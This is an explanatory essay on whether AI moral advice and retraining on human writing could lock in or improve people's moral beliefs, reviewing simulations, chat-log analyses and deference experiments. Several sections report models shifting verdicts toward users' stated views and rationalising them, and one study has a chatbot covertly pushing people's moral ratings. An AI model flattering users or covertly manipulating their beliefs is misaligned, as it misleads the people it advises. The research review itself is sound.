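When Qiu and colleagues introduce the lock-in hypothesis, they say a population may settle on false beliefs where objective truth is possible, such as the idea that the Sun goes round the Earth, and on harmful beliefs where it is not, such as those behind slavery and racism. Their proof covers only questions that have a correct answer, because it measures how far the group ends up from a correct value. Someone who thinks morality has no correct answers can still fear lock-in, but needs another argument for that fear.

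Someone who thinks moral questions do have correct answers might count as evidence a nurse's knowledge of what looking after violent parents does to a carer, or a daughter's knowledge of whether she regrets refusing to help. They might also count people's intuitions about particular cases, which many philosophers treat as roughly equivalent to observations. None of these fits the model neatly. People in one society often share the same mistaken intuitions, so they could end up wrong without any AI model, and the loop would only make them more confident.

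At the other extreme, people may learn morality entirely from what others tell them, as in the testimonial foundationalism that Jones defends. They would then have no private evidence for the loop to outweigh. Opinions might still become uniform and rigid, but the loop would not stop people from learning anything they would otherwise have learned.

Lock-in is therefore most worrying on a view between these two, on which people learn something about morality from their own lives and learn more over time. Many people think the history of opinion about slavery supports this view. If they are right, the model of lock-in describes a real danger that what people learn later would have little effect.

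### A simulated population

To see whether lock-in could happen with beliefs in ordinary language, Qiu and colleagues built a population of 100 agents, each one a copy of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano, with instructions to hold a certain opinion. The opinions came from r/ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit where people invite others to argue against them. There were four topics:

- whether public discourse had become stupider since Donald Trump's first election
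- whether population decline is good for future generations
- whether *Citizens United*, a US Supreme Court ruling, was the worst thing to happen to American politics
- whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis

In each round, the agents consulted an "authority", which was another copy of GPT-4.1-Nano with access to the group's opinions, and then restated their own. A larger model placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions. On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. The agents discussing Ginsburg began with an average close to 0.5 and were clustered around 0.9 after 200 rounds. One of them first said that Ginsburg's pride had damaged her legacy. After the authority told it that she had shown resilience and dedication, it said that her resilience justified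 her decision to stay.

This is weak evidence about people, mainly because the instructions largely produced the result. The agents were told that the authority was an expert on the topic and how much to trust it. They also had to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words and could not call the issue complex, so opinions near the middle of the scale were unlikely to last. People decide for themselves whom to trust, and they can say that an issue is complex.

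The agents and the authority were also all copies of GPT-4.1-Nano. If that model leaned towards defending Ginsburg, this shared bias could have moved the group that way without any double-counting, as in chains of learners with the same prior. The agents never received new evidence, so the simulation could not show whether they would have resisted it. Such resistance is part of what lock-in means, and Qiu and colleagues list it among the things they still want to test.

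They also report an earlier design, in which simulated users consulted a tutor and added what they learned to a shared list of at most 100 statements. In two of three runs, a single topic took over the whole list. It was research integrity in one run and the thalamus, a part of the brain, in the other. But the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the limit, so they concluded that the limit had mainly caused it and abandoned the design.

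### Real conversations with ChatGPT

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of lock-in among real users in WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 over a year. They used a language model to list the concepts in each conversation, then sorted more than five million of these concepts into a tree, with closely related ones on neighbouring branches. They classed the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion as "value-laden". Their main measure of diversity is roughly the distance in the tree between two randomly chosen concepts from users' messages.

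If people and models were reinforcing each other's ideas, the diversity of those ideas should fall over time. For value-laden concepts, diversity fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5-turbo, and both changes were statistically significant. People may have used the two models for different kinds of tasks, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains so large a difference.

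They also expected diversity to fall faster whenever OpenAI replaced a model with a version trained on newer human data. To test this, they looked for a kink, a sudden change in the slope of the trend, on the dates of three such replacements. Most other influences on conversations change gradually and should not produce a kink on exactly those days. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three. Two of the kinks held up fairly well under other measures of diversity. The third, at the last update of GPT-3.5-turbo, mostly lost statistical significance, and on one measure diversity went up.

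A final test examined whether individual users among the most active 1% wrote less varied messages after an update. All six estimates showed a decrease, but only two were statistically significant, and the estimate for the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

The kinks are the most interesting result, but they have other possible explanations. A new version has different strengths and answers differently from the old one, so people may use it for different things from the first day. If an update made the model much better at one kind of task, more conversations would concern that task, and diversity would fall even if nobody's opinions had changed. Qiu and colleagues do not know whether OpenAI trained the new versions on these particular conversations, and assume only that these conversations resemble ChatGPT conversations in general. They call the findings early-stage evidence,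 say they are unsure why the drops occurred, and recommend randomised experiments.

Even a clear fall in diversity would reveal as little about the accuracy of people's moral beliefs as similar wording does, because the measure records which subjects people raise, not what they think about them. For example, the measure could stay the same even if every daughter who wrote that she owed her violent father nothing changed her mind in the same week.

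## The view that the loop can improve moral judgement

In Qiu and colleagues' model of lock-in, people absorb whatever the AI model tells them and report it back. The case for optimism about the loop starts from the fact that real people also reject advice. When the woman asks about her father, the model may suggest things she had not considered, such as paying for a carer, asking his brother to help, or thinking about what her own children would see if he moved in. Over the following weeks she finds some of these points convincing and forgets the rest. She later tells the stranger on the forum only what convinced her, so her advice has been tested in a way that the model's reply had not. If thousands of people do the same, the next model learns from advice that people have already filtered, and its own advice should be a little better.

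Whether it really is better depends on what the sifting selects for. Computer scientists have studied such sifting in detail, but mostly on pictures, calculations and news summaries rather than moral advice.

### What a filter can do

Midjourney, a commercial image generator, offers four pictures for each request, and users pick one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only the enlarged pictures, so a developer who trains on it learns from users' choices. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens when developers repeat this process in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They give each output a reward, a number representing how much people like it, and assume that people usually choose outputs with higher rewards. If each new model trains only on the chosen outputs, the average reward climbs to the highest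 level that the first model could reach, and differences in reward disappear.

A version with two drafts shows how this could work for moral advice. Suppose a model gives every user two answers about the abusive parent, drawn at random from those it tends to give. When the two disagree, 60% of users pick the right one. If a share p of the answers is right in one generation, the share in the next is p + 0.2p(1 − p). The share rises from 50% to 55%, then 60%, and reaches 89% after ten generations and 99% after twenty. The gains are largest when the model's answers are evenly divided, and they stop when only one answer is left.

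But if 60% of users pick the wrong draft, the same process cuts the share of right answers to 11% in ten generations. Ferbach and colleagues' proof concerns only what people prefer. In their experiments with small photographs, selection amplified the biases of whatever did the choosing.

The main reason for optimism about filters is that a model may produce good answers without being able to tell which they are. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a model to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that characterise a grid of figures. The model's first choice was within 1% of the correct answer about 20% of the time. At least one of 50 candidate answers to each problem was that accurate 60% of the time. A perfect filter could therefore have tripled the model's accuracy without teaching it anything new.

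Feng and colleagues also worked out how good a filter must be. If it keeps a correct answer with probability φ and a mistaken one with probability ψ, the next model's accuracy depends on whether the share of mistakes before filtering is above or below

1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

With unlimited data, the next model learns the rule behind whichever answers are more common after filtering, so it is always right if the current model's error rate is below this threshold and always wrong if it is above. Without a filter, the threshold is 50%. The careful listener described earlier, who passes on 90% of correct claims and 60% of mistaken ones, would raise it to 60%, so a model that was wrong 55% of the time could train a successor that was always right. A filter with the opposite bias would lower the threshold to 40%. A model that was wrong 45% of the time could then train a successor that was always wrong,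 although without the filter its successor would have been always right. The proof covers simple programs that sort items into two groups, so a chat assistant would probably not reach such extremes.

A more capable model is not always better at selecting training data. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 write news summaries, then trained it further on a selection of them. When Llama-3, which writes better summaries, made the selection, Llama-2 did about as well as it did with a random selection. Llama-2 improved more when it made the selection itself.

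In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied many rounds of filtering a model's output with a filter that could be mistaken. Filtering helps at first because it removes some of the random error in the output, but in the long run the model converges on the estimate that the filter treats as correct. A stricter filter speeds up this convergence but does not change the estimate the model reaches.

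Suppose again that the right amount of care for an abusive parent is 10 out of 100, and that the filter favours answers near 20. If each round halves the model's distance from 20, a model that starts at 60 moves to 40, then 30, then 25, which cuts its error from 50 points to 15. A model that starts at 4 first moves closer to the truth, to 12, but then moves to 16 and 18 and keeps approaching 20, so its error grows from 6 points to nearly 10.

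Yi and colleagues also tested filtering on pictures of handwritten digits. They trained their first model on only 500 real images. In each round, a filter trained on 60,000 real images kept the most realistic 10% of the model's output for the next round of training. After 40 rounds, the model scored 21.2 on a measure of image quality where lower is better, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on all 60,000 images. Without a filter, quality fell sharply.

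The improvement came from the 60,000 images used to train the filter. Filters trained on fewer images gave smaller gains, and some made the model worse. In the loop, a similar improvement would have to come from people's own reflection on moral questions.

### When the filter learns from the model

People's reflection may change as they read more AI advice. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this possibility to the theory of filtering. In its analysis, users choose among a model's outputs, the next model learns from their choices, and their preferences then shift slightly towards what the new model usually produces. If models train only on the chosen outputs, any kind of output with a large enough initial lead eventually takes over.

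In the main experiment, an image generator initially produced ten kinds of picture in roughly equal numbers, and simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes. After 20 rounds, more than 95% of the pictures showed aeroplanes. When the users initially preferred cats, pictures of cats came to dominate instead.

The experiment does not prove that changing preferences caused the result, since a fixed preference for aeroplanes would have had much the same effect. But the theory shows a weakness in the optimistic view. If people learned what to think about abusive parents from earlier models, a common mistake will look right to them, and they will keep it when they sift the next model's advice.

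Fresh data can prevent a takeover. When real photographs made up 90% of each round's training data, the ten kinds of picture stayed nearly equal whatever users had first preferred. Wei and colleagues also found that developers can protect rare kinds of picture with less real data if they choose it carefully. The researchers wanted each of four kinds to stay above 8% of the output. A training set with one-third real data, weighted towards those four kinds, met this target, but one with half real data, evenly mixed, did not. A developer could protect minority moral views in the same way, but would first have to decide which views deserved protection.

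### A model that favours the majority

Selection can also happen without anybody choosing between drafts. Suppose that each new model favours the majority by squaring the odds between the right answer and the wrong one, as in the earlier example of a low temperature. If h is the share of people who are right after the last round of advice, the new model's accuracy is

m = h² / (h² + (1 − h)²).

This is as if the model consulted two people at random and answered only when they agreed. If 60% of people are right, two of them will both be right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time, so when they agree they are right about 69% of the time.

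The rest of the loop works as before. Half the people defer to the model (d = 0.5), and the other half judge correctly at the unaided rate r. The first model learns from people who have had no AI advice.

| Generation | Model, r = 0.6 | People, r = 0.6 | Model, r = 0.4 | People, r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 65% | 31% | 35% |
| 2 | 77% | 68% | 23% | 32% |
| 3 | 82% | 71% | 18% | 29% |
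| 5 | 88% | 74% | 12% | 26% |
| Long run | 90% | 75% | 10% | 25% |

*Share of correct answers when half of people defer to a model that favours the majority.*

If 60% of people would judge correctly unaided, the loop settles with people right 75% of the time and the model right 90% of the time. These figures are stable because the model squares people's odds of being right, from 3 to 1 (75%) to 9 to 1 (90%), and people end up at 75%, the average of their unaided 60% and the model's 90%. A model that copied people exactly would have left them at 60%, so here the optimist is right that the loop can lastingly improve people's judgement. But if only 40% would judge correctly unaided, the loop settles with people right 25% of the time and the model 10%. The loop therefore makes people more accurate on questions that most of them would already get right, and less accurate on questions that most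 would get wrong.

Moral reliability can rise overall while this happens. Suppose that 60% of people are right about each of 70 questions, and 40% are right about each of another 30. Unaided, people are right 54% of the time on average. The loop raises this to 60%, and the models' accuracy to 66%. But on the 30 questions where people most needed help, the share who are right falls from 40% to 25%.

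Slavery is a historical example of a majority error. For centuries most writers in slave-owning societies accepted it, and few enslaved people could publish their views. Suppose 10% of people in such a society would condemn slavery if they judged alone. If half the population defers to a model that favours the majority view, the share who condemn slavery falls to about 5%, and the model condemns it in 0.3% of its answers.

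Now suppose that people's own judgement improves, perhaps because more of them hear from those who have escaped slavery, until 60% would condemn it unaided. If half of people still defer to the model, the share who condemn slavery rises to close to 75% within about a dozen generations. If nine in ten defer, the model never stops giving the old majority's answer, those who defer keep repeating it, and only about 6% of people condemn slavery. Even if everyone who judged alone condemned it, the share would reach only about 11%. In that case, a model that copied people exactly would eventually bring the share to 100%.

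An optimist could object that abolitionists changed people's minds by giving them reasons, and that a model could spread those reasons too. This would raise r in the arithmetic, and the effect could be very large near the halfway point, where raising r from 40% to 60% moves people from 25% right to 75% right. But a model that usually gives the majority's verdict will probably give the majority's reasons as well.

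### How people rate AI moral advice

If people could reliably recognise good moral advice, their ratings could be used to filter out bad advice. Some studies find that people rate AI advice highly. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Dillion and colleagues, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) asked people to evaluate justifications written by people and by language models for moral and non-moral choices. Participants had no overall preference for the human justifications, and in particularly difficult moral cases they favoured the models'.

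But ratings measure how good advice seems to people, which is why the word "perceived" matters in the title of Dillion and colleagues' paper. In experiments by Garcia and colleagues, participants were less likely to agree with a justification if they believed an AI had written it, whether or not one had. They guessed who had written it better than chance, but were right less than 75% of the time. A justification's length, typing errors and use of "I" influenced how far people agreed with it or whether they thought an AI had written it, even though typing errors have no bearing on whether a moral argument is sound.

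Even raters who ignored style would tend to prefer advice they already agreed with. If each rater picked the draft that matched her own opinion, the right draft would win only as often as the raters were right. In the society where 10% of people condemn slavery, nine raters in ten would choose the draft that defended it. Their ratings would then favour the majority view even if the model did not.

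Researchers who test models face the same problem. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' answers with a reference standard, such as the judgements of experts or of people recruited online. Only ten assessed whether an answer was within the range of reasonable moral opinion. A model that matched every reference answer would get a perfect score even if some of those answers were wrong.

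### Verdicts that change under pressure

Sifting can improve people's views only if models sometimes give advice that differs from what the user thinks, and sycophancy makes this less likely. Tennant and colleagues measured sycophancy in 48,000 simulated conversations with four models, using 200 dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree. Half the dilemmas came from everyday life and half were about choices an AI agent might face. The simulated user described the dilemma, gave one reason for acting and one against, and asked what to do. The researchers varied the order of the two reasons, whether they came in one message or two, and whether the user first stated a preference. Another model scored the final advice from −1 (definitely do not do it) to 1 (definitely do it).

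GPT-5.4 Pro and two Gemini models moved towards the user's stated preference, but only by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant movement. The way the reasons were presented had a larger effect. Swapping the order of the two reasons switched the advice between acting and not acting in 13% to 22% of cases, and splitting them between two messages switched it in 10% to 24%. When the reasons came in separate messages, the models tended to favour the later one. A woman who mentioned her father's violence before his stroke might therefore get different advice than if she had mentioned the stroke first.

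Other results were more encouraging. The models ignored irrelevant remarks about the weather but usually changed their advice when the user raised a relevant new fact, with shifts of up to 0.66 points in the everyday dilemmas. However, the study measured only consistency, so a model that always gave the same wrong advice would have done well.

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether models give way more readily to good advice than to bad. They collected 972,000 responses from nine models to factual and moral questions with two possible answers. The moral questions came from ETHICS, a widely used test that specifies which answers count as correct. The researchers told the models that experts or most people favoured one answer, without giving a reason. Under the strongest pressure on moral questions, models abandoned a correct answer 37.1% of the time and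 a wrong one 36.8% of the time. On factual questions, they abandoned a correct answer 31.8% of the time and a wrong one 40.2% of the time, so they gave way more readily when the pressure favoured the correct answer.

The result for moral questions is less informative than it looks. Before any pressure, the models gave the answer marked correct in ETHICS only 50.3% of the time, no better than chance. A model whose answers are unrelated to the test's answers could hardly tell pressure towards the test's answers from pressure away from them. Most of the nine models were also from 2024.

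If a model did give way equally often when it was right and when it was wrong, though, users would lose some of the benefit of consulting it. Suppose that the model is right 80% of the time, its users are right 60% of the time, and it gives way in 37% of their disagreements. If the model and its users err independently, its accuracy falls to about 73%, which removes more than a third of its 20-point advantage over them.

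Zhou, Littlejohn and colleagues (2026), in *The Moral Cost of Agreement*, found that models may yield more to a user's disapproval of a behaviour than to strong approval. They had three versions of GPT-5.4 rate 25 morally ambiguous situations from −5 (not acceptable) to +5 (acceptable), and collected 12,375 ratings. When the user called the behaviour wrong, the ratings moved fairly consistently towards the user's. When the user strongly approved of it, the ratings moved only weakly towards the user's or moved away. If personal advice works the same way, a daughter who calls her own refusal selfish may meet less resistance from a model than one who is proud of it.

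The loop cannot select for better views when the model's advice merely echoes the user. If the woman already thought she owed her father nothing, and the model agreed for that reason, its advice will probably survive a month of reflection whether or not it is right, and she will then post her original opinion on the forum.

### Whether better models would fix this

Optimists can reply that these faults belong to particular models and that developers may be able to correct them. Models that reason at length before answering might give more weight to a user's arguments and less to what she wants to hear. The evidence so far is not encouraging. The four models in the study by Tennant and colleagues used their default reasoning settings and still changed their advice, although the study did not compare them with models that answered without reasoning first. When Kim and Flanigan told their models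 to reason step by step, the models abandoned correct moral answers 50.7% of the time and wrong ones 51.0% of the time, both up from about 37%. But those were older models told to reason, and newer models trained to reason well might do better.

Developers could also have models give the best case against whatever the user believes, which might make people defer less. Suppose that only a quarter of people, instead of half, defer to the model that favours the majority. If 40% would be right unaided, the loop now settles with 36% right instead of 25%. If 60% would be right unaided, it settles with 64% right instead of 75%. Less deference therefore limits both the harm and the benefit. Arguing with people would do more good if it also improved their own judgement, which would raise r.

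Making the models more independent also had a mixed effect. When Kim and Flanigan told them to judge moral questions without regard to outside opinion, the models abandoned correct answers only 16.3% of the time, but wrong ones only 17.2% of the time.

A third possibility is to train models on reasons as well as verdicts. Snoswell and colleagues argue that models understand morality much better than they behave. They also point out that checking an answer is generally easier than producing one, so developers could use good evaluators to train better models. But whoever checks a moral argument needs some moral judgement.

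Still, a filter can select views by the reasons given for them, not only by how many people hold them. A reader of an argument for slavery can ask whether its author would accept the same argument for his own enslavement. A filter that rejected arguments failing this test could favour the abolitionists even when they were a small minority.

But models can also produce bad reasons for a conclusion they have reached under pressure. Kim and Flanigan examined 500 cases in which a model had reasoned step by step and still given way to misleading pressure. The model had reasoned to the correct answer before giving the wrong one in 35% of cases on factual questions, but in only 16% on moral questions. In 82% of the moral cases, the pressure had distorted the reasoning itself. Tennant and colleagues found that models were most likely to use language that rationalised the user's preference just after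 the user had stated it. If developers trained the next model on such reasoning, it would learn to argue for its users' opinions as well as repeat them.

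## Whether AI advice changes moral beliefs and reaches later models

All five views assume that people who ask a model about morals come to believe some of what it tells them, and that what they write afterwards changes the answers of later models. If nobody believed the advice, the woman's question about her father would not affect what she posts a month later. Her post would also not affect the next model if that model's moral answers depended only on its developer's other choices. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, psychologists have tested many times whether people come to believe a model's moral advice, but there is much less evidence on whether what people write changes later models' answers.

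### How far advice moves people

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl ran one of the first experiments three weeks after ChatGPT's release and reported it in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023). They first asked ChatGPT several times whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got arguments both for and against. They then showed one of these answers to each of 1,851 US residents and asked for their own judgement of a trolley dilemma. In the bridge version, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), by the same researchers, reports that 63% of participants thought it right to push him after reading an argument for the sacrifice, compared with 25% after reading an argument against it.

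These figures give a rough value for d, the share of people who defer. If a share d of participants give whatever answer the advice recommends and the others ignore it, the gap between the two advice groups is d, which is 0.38 here. That share includes anyone ChatGPT's arguments convinced, as well as those who simply took its word.

To separate the two, Krügel and his colleagues ran a second experiment with 1,269 people, later published as *Justification optional* (2026). They removed the argument from half of the answers, leaving a bare recommendation, which Hills calls pure moral testimony. With the argument, 70% of people thought pushing the stranger was right when ChatGPT advised it, compared with 27% when ChatGPT advised against it. Without the argument, the figures were 77% and 23%. The argument made no significant difference, whether participants thought the advice came from ChatGPT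 or from a human "moral advisor".

These values of d are probably near the top of the range. The researchers chose the bridge dilemma for the second experiment because advice had affected it so strongly in the first. They also analyzed only participants who could later say who had advised them and what the advice was. In the first experiment, that left 767 people, or 41% of the sample. Someone who never took in the advice cannot have followed it. If none of the excluded participants were influenced, d in the whole sample would be about 0.16.

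Landes and colleagues used problems more like those people might bring to a chatbot. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. British participants marked what should be done on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one. In the first study, 189 people read advice that GPT-4o had written. Those who read altruistic advice ended up about 13 points closer to the altruistic end than those who read selfish advice. Participants considered a human philosopher more trustworthy than ChatGPT, but the advice shifted their answers by about the same amount whether the researchers attributed it to the philosopher or to ChatGPT.

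In the second study, 490 people tried out a chatbot before it advised them on a moral dilemma. For half of them, the chatbot was deliberately useless in the trial. It told one user whose teammates weren't pulling their weight to try daily interpretive dance. Participants rated this chatbot far lower than the good one, but its advice on the dilemma influenced them no less. This weakens Coady's argument that a popular adviser is probably popular because it is reliable. If people follow moral advice from a chatbot that has just given useless answers, the number of its followers is poor evidence of its reliability.

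The third study gave 663 people selfish advice followed by good reasons, a neutral summary of the dilemma, or absurd reasons, such as that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the higher price. On a scale from −50 (selfish) to 50 (altruistic), the average answer in the first two groups combined fell from 25.3 to 16.9. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with the neutral summary. Advice with absurd reasons moved people about 7 points towards altruism, but Landes and colleagues had not predicted this and advise caution about it. They conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and defer to it if it does.

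"No more" here means that the researchers found no significant difference. The group without reasons moved by 6.9 points, which implies that the group with good reasons moved by about 10. Reasons may help a little, and a larger study might have shown it. But participants given good reasons said more often that the advice had made them rethink, so people seem to overestimate how much the reasons matter.

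The shifts in these studies are much smaller than in the bridge dilemma. In the third study, participants began about 75 points from the selfish end and moved 8.4 points towards it, or 11% of the way. The formula for human accuracy, h = (1 − d)r + dm, gives the same result whether a share d of people defer completely or everyone gives the advice a weight of d, so d is about 0.11 here. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) cites earlier research on advice in general, which found that people gave others' views a weight of only about 20% to 30%.

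*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) compared advice with no advice, which the trolley experiments had not done. The first study had 1,168 participants, mostly German students. The advice was either deontological (keeping to a moral rule whatever the result) or utilitarian (choosing whatever has the best results overall). Deontological advice from an AI multiplied the odds of a deontological choice by 1.75, which raises the chance from about 42% to 56% for a typical participant and dilemma. Utilitarian advice had practically no effect (an odds ratio of 0.98). Advice from a human expert showed the same pattern.

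Overall, participants chose what the AI recommended 54.8% of the time. This shows little deference, because the researchers had picked each recommendation at random and people who ignored the advice would still have agreed with about half of it. An effect size (d) of about 0.10 is enough to explain the agreement above one half.

| Experiment | Participants in the study | Effect of AI advice | Rough value of d |
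|---|---|---|---|
| Krügel and colleagues, first experiment, bridge | 767 | 63% against 25% | 0.38 |
| Krügel and colleagues, second experiment, with argument | 1,269 | 70% against 27% | 0.43 |
| Krügel and colleagues, second experiment, no argument | 1,269 | 77% against 23% | 0.54 |
| Landes and colleagues, first study | 189 | 13 points out of 100 | 0.13 |
| Landes and colleagues, third study, good or no reasons | 663 | 8.4 points out of 75 | 0.11 |
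| Wolff, first study | 1,168 | followed 54.8% of random advice | 0.10 |

*The last column is this reference's own arithmetic, not a figure from the papers.*

Wolff's result suggests that d may depend on what the advice is. The simple model of the loop assumed that people accept all advice equally readily, so opinion eventually returns to what people would think unaided. Suppose instead that 24% of people follow deontological advice, as his odds ratio implies, and nobody follows utilitarian advice. If 42% of people would make the deontological choice unaided and each new model copies people exactly, the share making that choice settles at about 49%. The loop would permanently favour the more persuasive kind of answer, whether or not it was correct.

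But the asymmetry may not be general. Two of the eight dilemmas Wolff analysed were not moral, one of them a choice between a train and a bus, and it is unclear what a deontological answer to those would be. Many participants in the trolley experiments accepted the utilitarian advice to push the stranger. In Wolff's second study, which used everyday dilemmas, altruistic and egoistic advice both had an effect.

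Wolff also found that most participants followed advice when an AI and a human both gave it. A daughter may therefore be more likely to defer once her friends start repeating what models told them. People who scored higher on a wisdom questionnaire also followed advice more often, though this effect was tiny and was one of several that Wolff looked for. If better judges really do defer more, those who still judge alone will be worse judges than average, which contradicts another assumption of the simple model.

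### Whether the change lasts

If a person's opinion changes for only an hour, the change will rarely appear in a forum post they write a month later. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) followed 124 people for three weeks. Participants first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed all 20 with a version of GPT-4o set up to argue from either deontological or utilitarian principles, and two weeks after that they judged the dilemmas alone again. The researchers measured each person's concern for rules and concern for results separately, because a single answer to a trolley dilemma mixes the two.

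Each version of the model strengthened the inclination it argued for and left the other unchanged. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The study had no group without a model, but practice with the dilemmas cannot explain the results because the two groups changed in different ways. A bigger weakness is that participants judged the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

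*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which the effect even grew. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. For each act, they then talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In half of the conversations the chatbot tried to change their rating without telling them, and in the other half it talked about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs. Participants found both kinds of chatbot equally convincing.

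Among people the chatbot had urged to be stricter, ratings on a scale from 1 to 9 rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the conversation and were at 4.7 two weeks later. Among those it had urged to be more lenient, ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. The standardised effect sizes grew between the conversation and the follow-up, but neither group's ratings changed significantly in that time, so it is safer to conclude that the change lasted than that it grew. The conversations had no lasting overall effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts.

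The design also made some of the movement likely even if the chatbot had no influence. The chatbot argued for leniency whenever someone's first rating was above 5 and for strictness whenever it was below. High and low ratings are often partly due to chance, so people who give them tend to answer closer to the middle the next time. The average for the neutral conversations would not show this drift, because it combined high and low ratings, which would move in opposite directions. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled this explanation out.

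Landes and colleagues did not follow up with their participants. They suspect that the effects they found may be short-lived because people deferred instead of thinking the matter through. Twenty conversations about moral principles may have a more lasting effect than four sentences about a laptop.

Lasting changes matter because they affect what people think when they judge alone. The simple model kept unaided accuracy, r, fixed. Suppose instead that in each generation r moves a fraction s of the way towards the current model's accuracy. If the first model's accuracy is m₀ and people's unaided accuracy starts at r₀, people and models eventually settle at

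[s × m₀ + (1 − d) × r₀] / (s + 1 − d).

With m₀ = 0.5, r₀ = 0.7, d = 0.5 and s = 0.3, the result is 62.5%, compared with 70% in the simple model. If the first AI model is right 90% of the time, the result is 77.5%. The first AI model's influence, whether good or bad, no longer fades completely. Nobody knows how large s is, because these experiments lasted only weeks and a generation of models takes months or years.

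### From the laboratory to the population

In an experiment, everyone gets advice, but outside it most people never ask a model about a given moral question. If one adult child in ten asks a chatbot about an abusive parent and a fifth of those accept its answer, d among adult children is 0.02, rather than the 0.2 it would be if all of them had asked. Landes and colleagues cite evidence that people seldom ask chatbots for moral advice.

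People who do ask AI models for advice may be easier or harder to influence than paid volunteers. A woman who can't decide what to do about her father has more reason to accept an answer than a volunteer with an opinion about laptops. But she also has much more at stake, knows things the model doesn't and can talk to her brother. She may also ask only for reassurance, in which case the advice would make her more confident without changing her mind.

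The experiments also used one-sided advice. Krügel and his colleagues note that ChatGPT soon stopped taking sides on the trolley problem. A model that presents both sides gives users no verdict to defer to. On the other hand, a single session cannot show how years of daily use would affect people's moral beliefs. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of military cadets who received moral advice from an AI, leaves open whether repeated advice would eventually lead people to adopt the AI's moral outlook.

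This uncertainty matters more for some of the five views than for others. In the earlier calculation where each new model spoils 5% of correct answers, a d of 0.02 hardly changes the models' long-run accuracy, and even 0.38 lowers it only from 66.5% to 64.5%. The value of agreement is more sensitive to d. In the example of the 101 judges, the majority was right less often even when only a tenth of them followed the same model. The everyday dilemmas gave a d of a tenth or slightly more. If a whole population deferred to one model that much, agreement would lose some of its value while individual accuracy barely changed.

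Lock-in requires the most deference, at least if the AI model averages people's evidence, because people must then trust the model more than their own evidence. In the everyday dilemmas, people moved much less than halfway towards the advice.

### Why deference matters even when the advice is true

Suppose the model is right that the woman owes her father nothing. Several philosophers think that if she simply took its word, she would still lack moral understanding, an important grasp of why an act is right or wrong. Hills holds that someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain why in her own words and work out what would follow if the circumstances were different. Robert Hopkins allows that moral testimony might give people knowledge, but argues that they should not rely on it without grasping the moral grounds themselves. McGrath connects the oddness of moral deference with the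 idea that a good person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right.

In 2014, Robert Howell imagined an app called Google Morals that answers any moral question. He worried that even if its answers were always right, someone who relied on it would lack the feelings and habits that normally go with a moral belief. For example, a woman might refuse to take her father in on the app's advice and still feel that she was abandoning him.

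Paulina Sliwa defends moral testimony. People often seek moral advice when they are upset, inexperienced or likely to favour themselves, and asking someone with better judgement seems sensible, even admirable. She argues that the standard examples look bad for other reasons. Some questions are so easy that nobody should need to ask, and others are so disputed that the adviser has no special claim to be believed. The woman who was beaten as a child may feel too guilty to judge her own case well, and a correct answer could protect her from years of harm.

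Sliwa may be right about the woman's decision, but the loop also depends on how well she judges other cases later. If she knows only the verdict, she may not know what difference it would make if her father had reformed, or what to tell a friend whose mother was neglectful but never violent. The ability Hills describes is largely the ability to judge new cases without help. If widespread deference weakened that ability, r would fall.

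A fall in unaided accuracy, r, can outweigh the benefit of a good adviser. Suppose that the first model is right 90% of the time, that half of people defer to it, and that relying on it lowers unaided accuracy from 70% to 60%. After the first round of advice, 75% of people are right, up from 70% before anyone consulted a model. If the next model learns from those people and is right as often as they are, 67.5% of people are right after the second round, then about 64% after the third. The share approaches 60% because the first model's influence fades with each round, and it stays there for as long as unaided accuracy does.

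Advice could also raise r. A user who follows the model's reasoning about what her children would see if their grandfather moved in may judge the next case better. It is discouraging that advice shifts people's judgments about as much without reasons as with them, although someone can learn from an argument that did not change her verdict.

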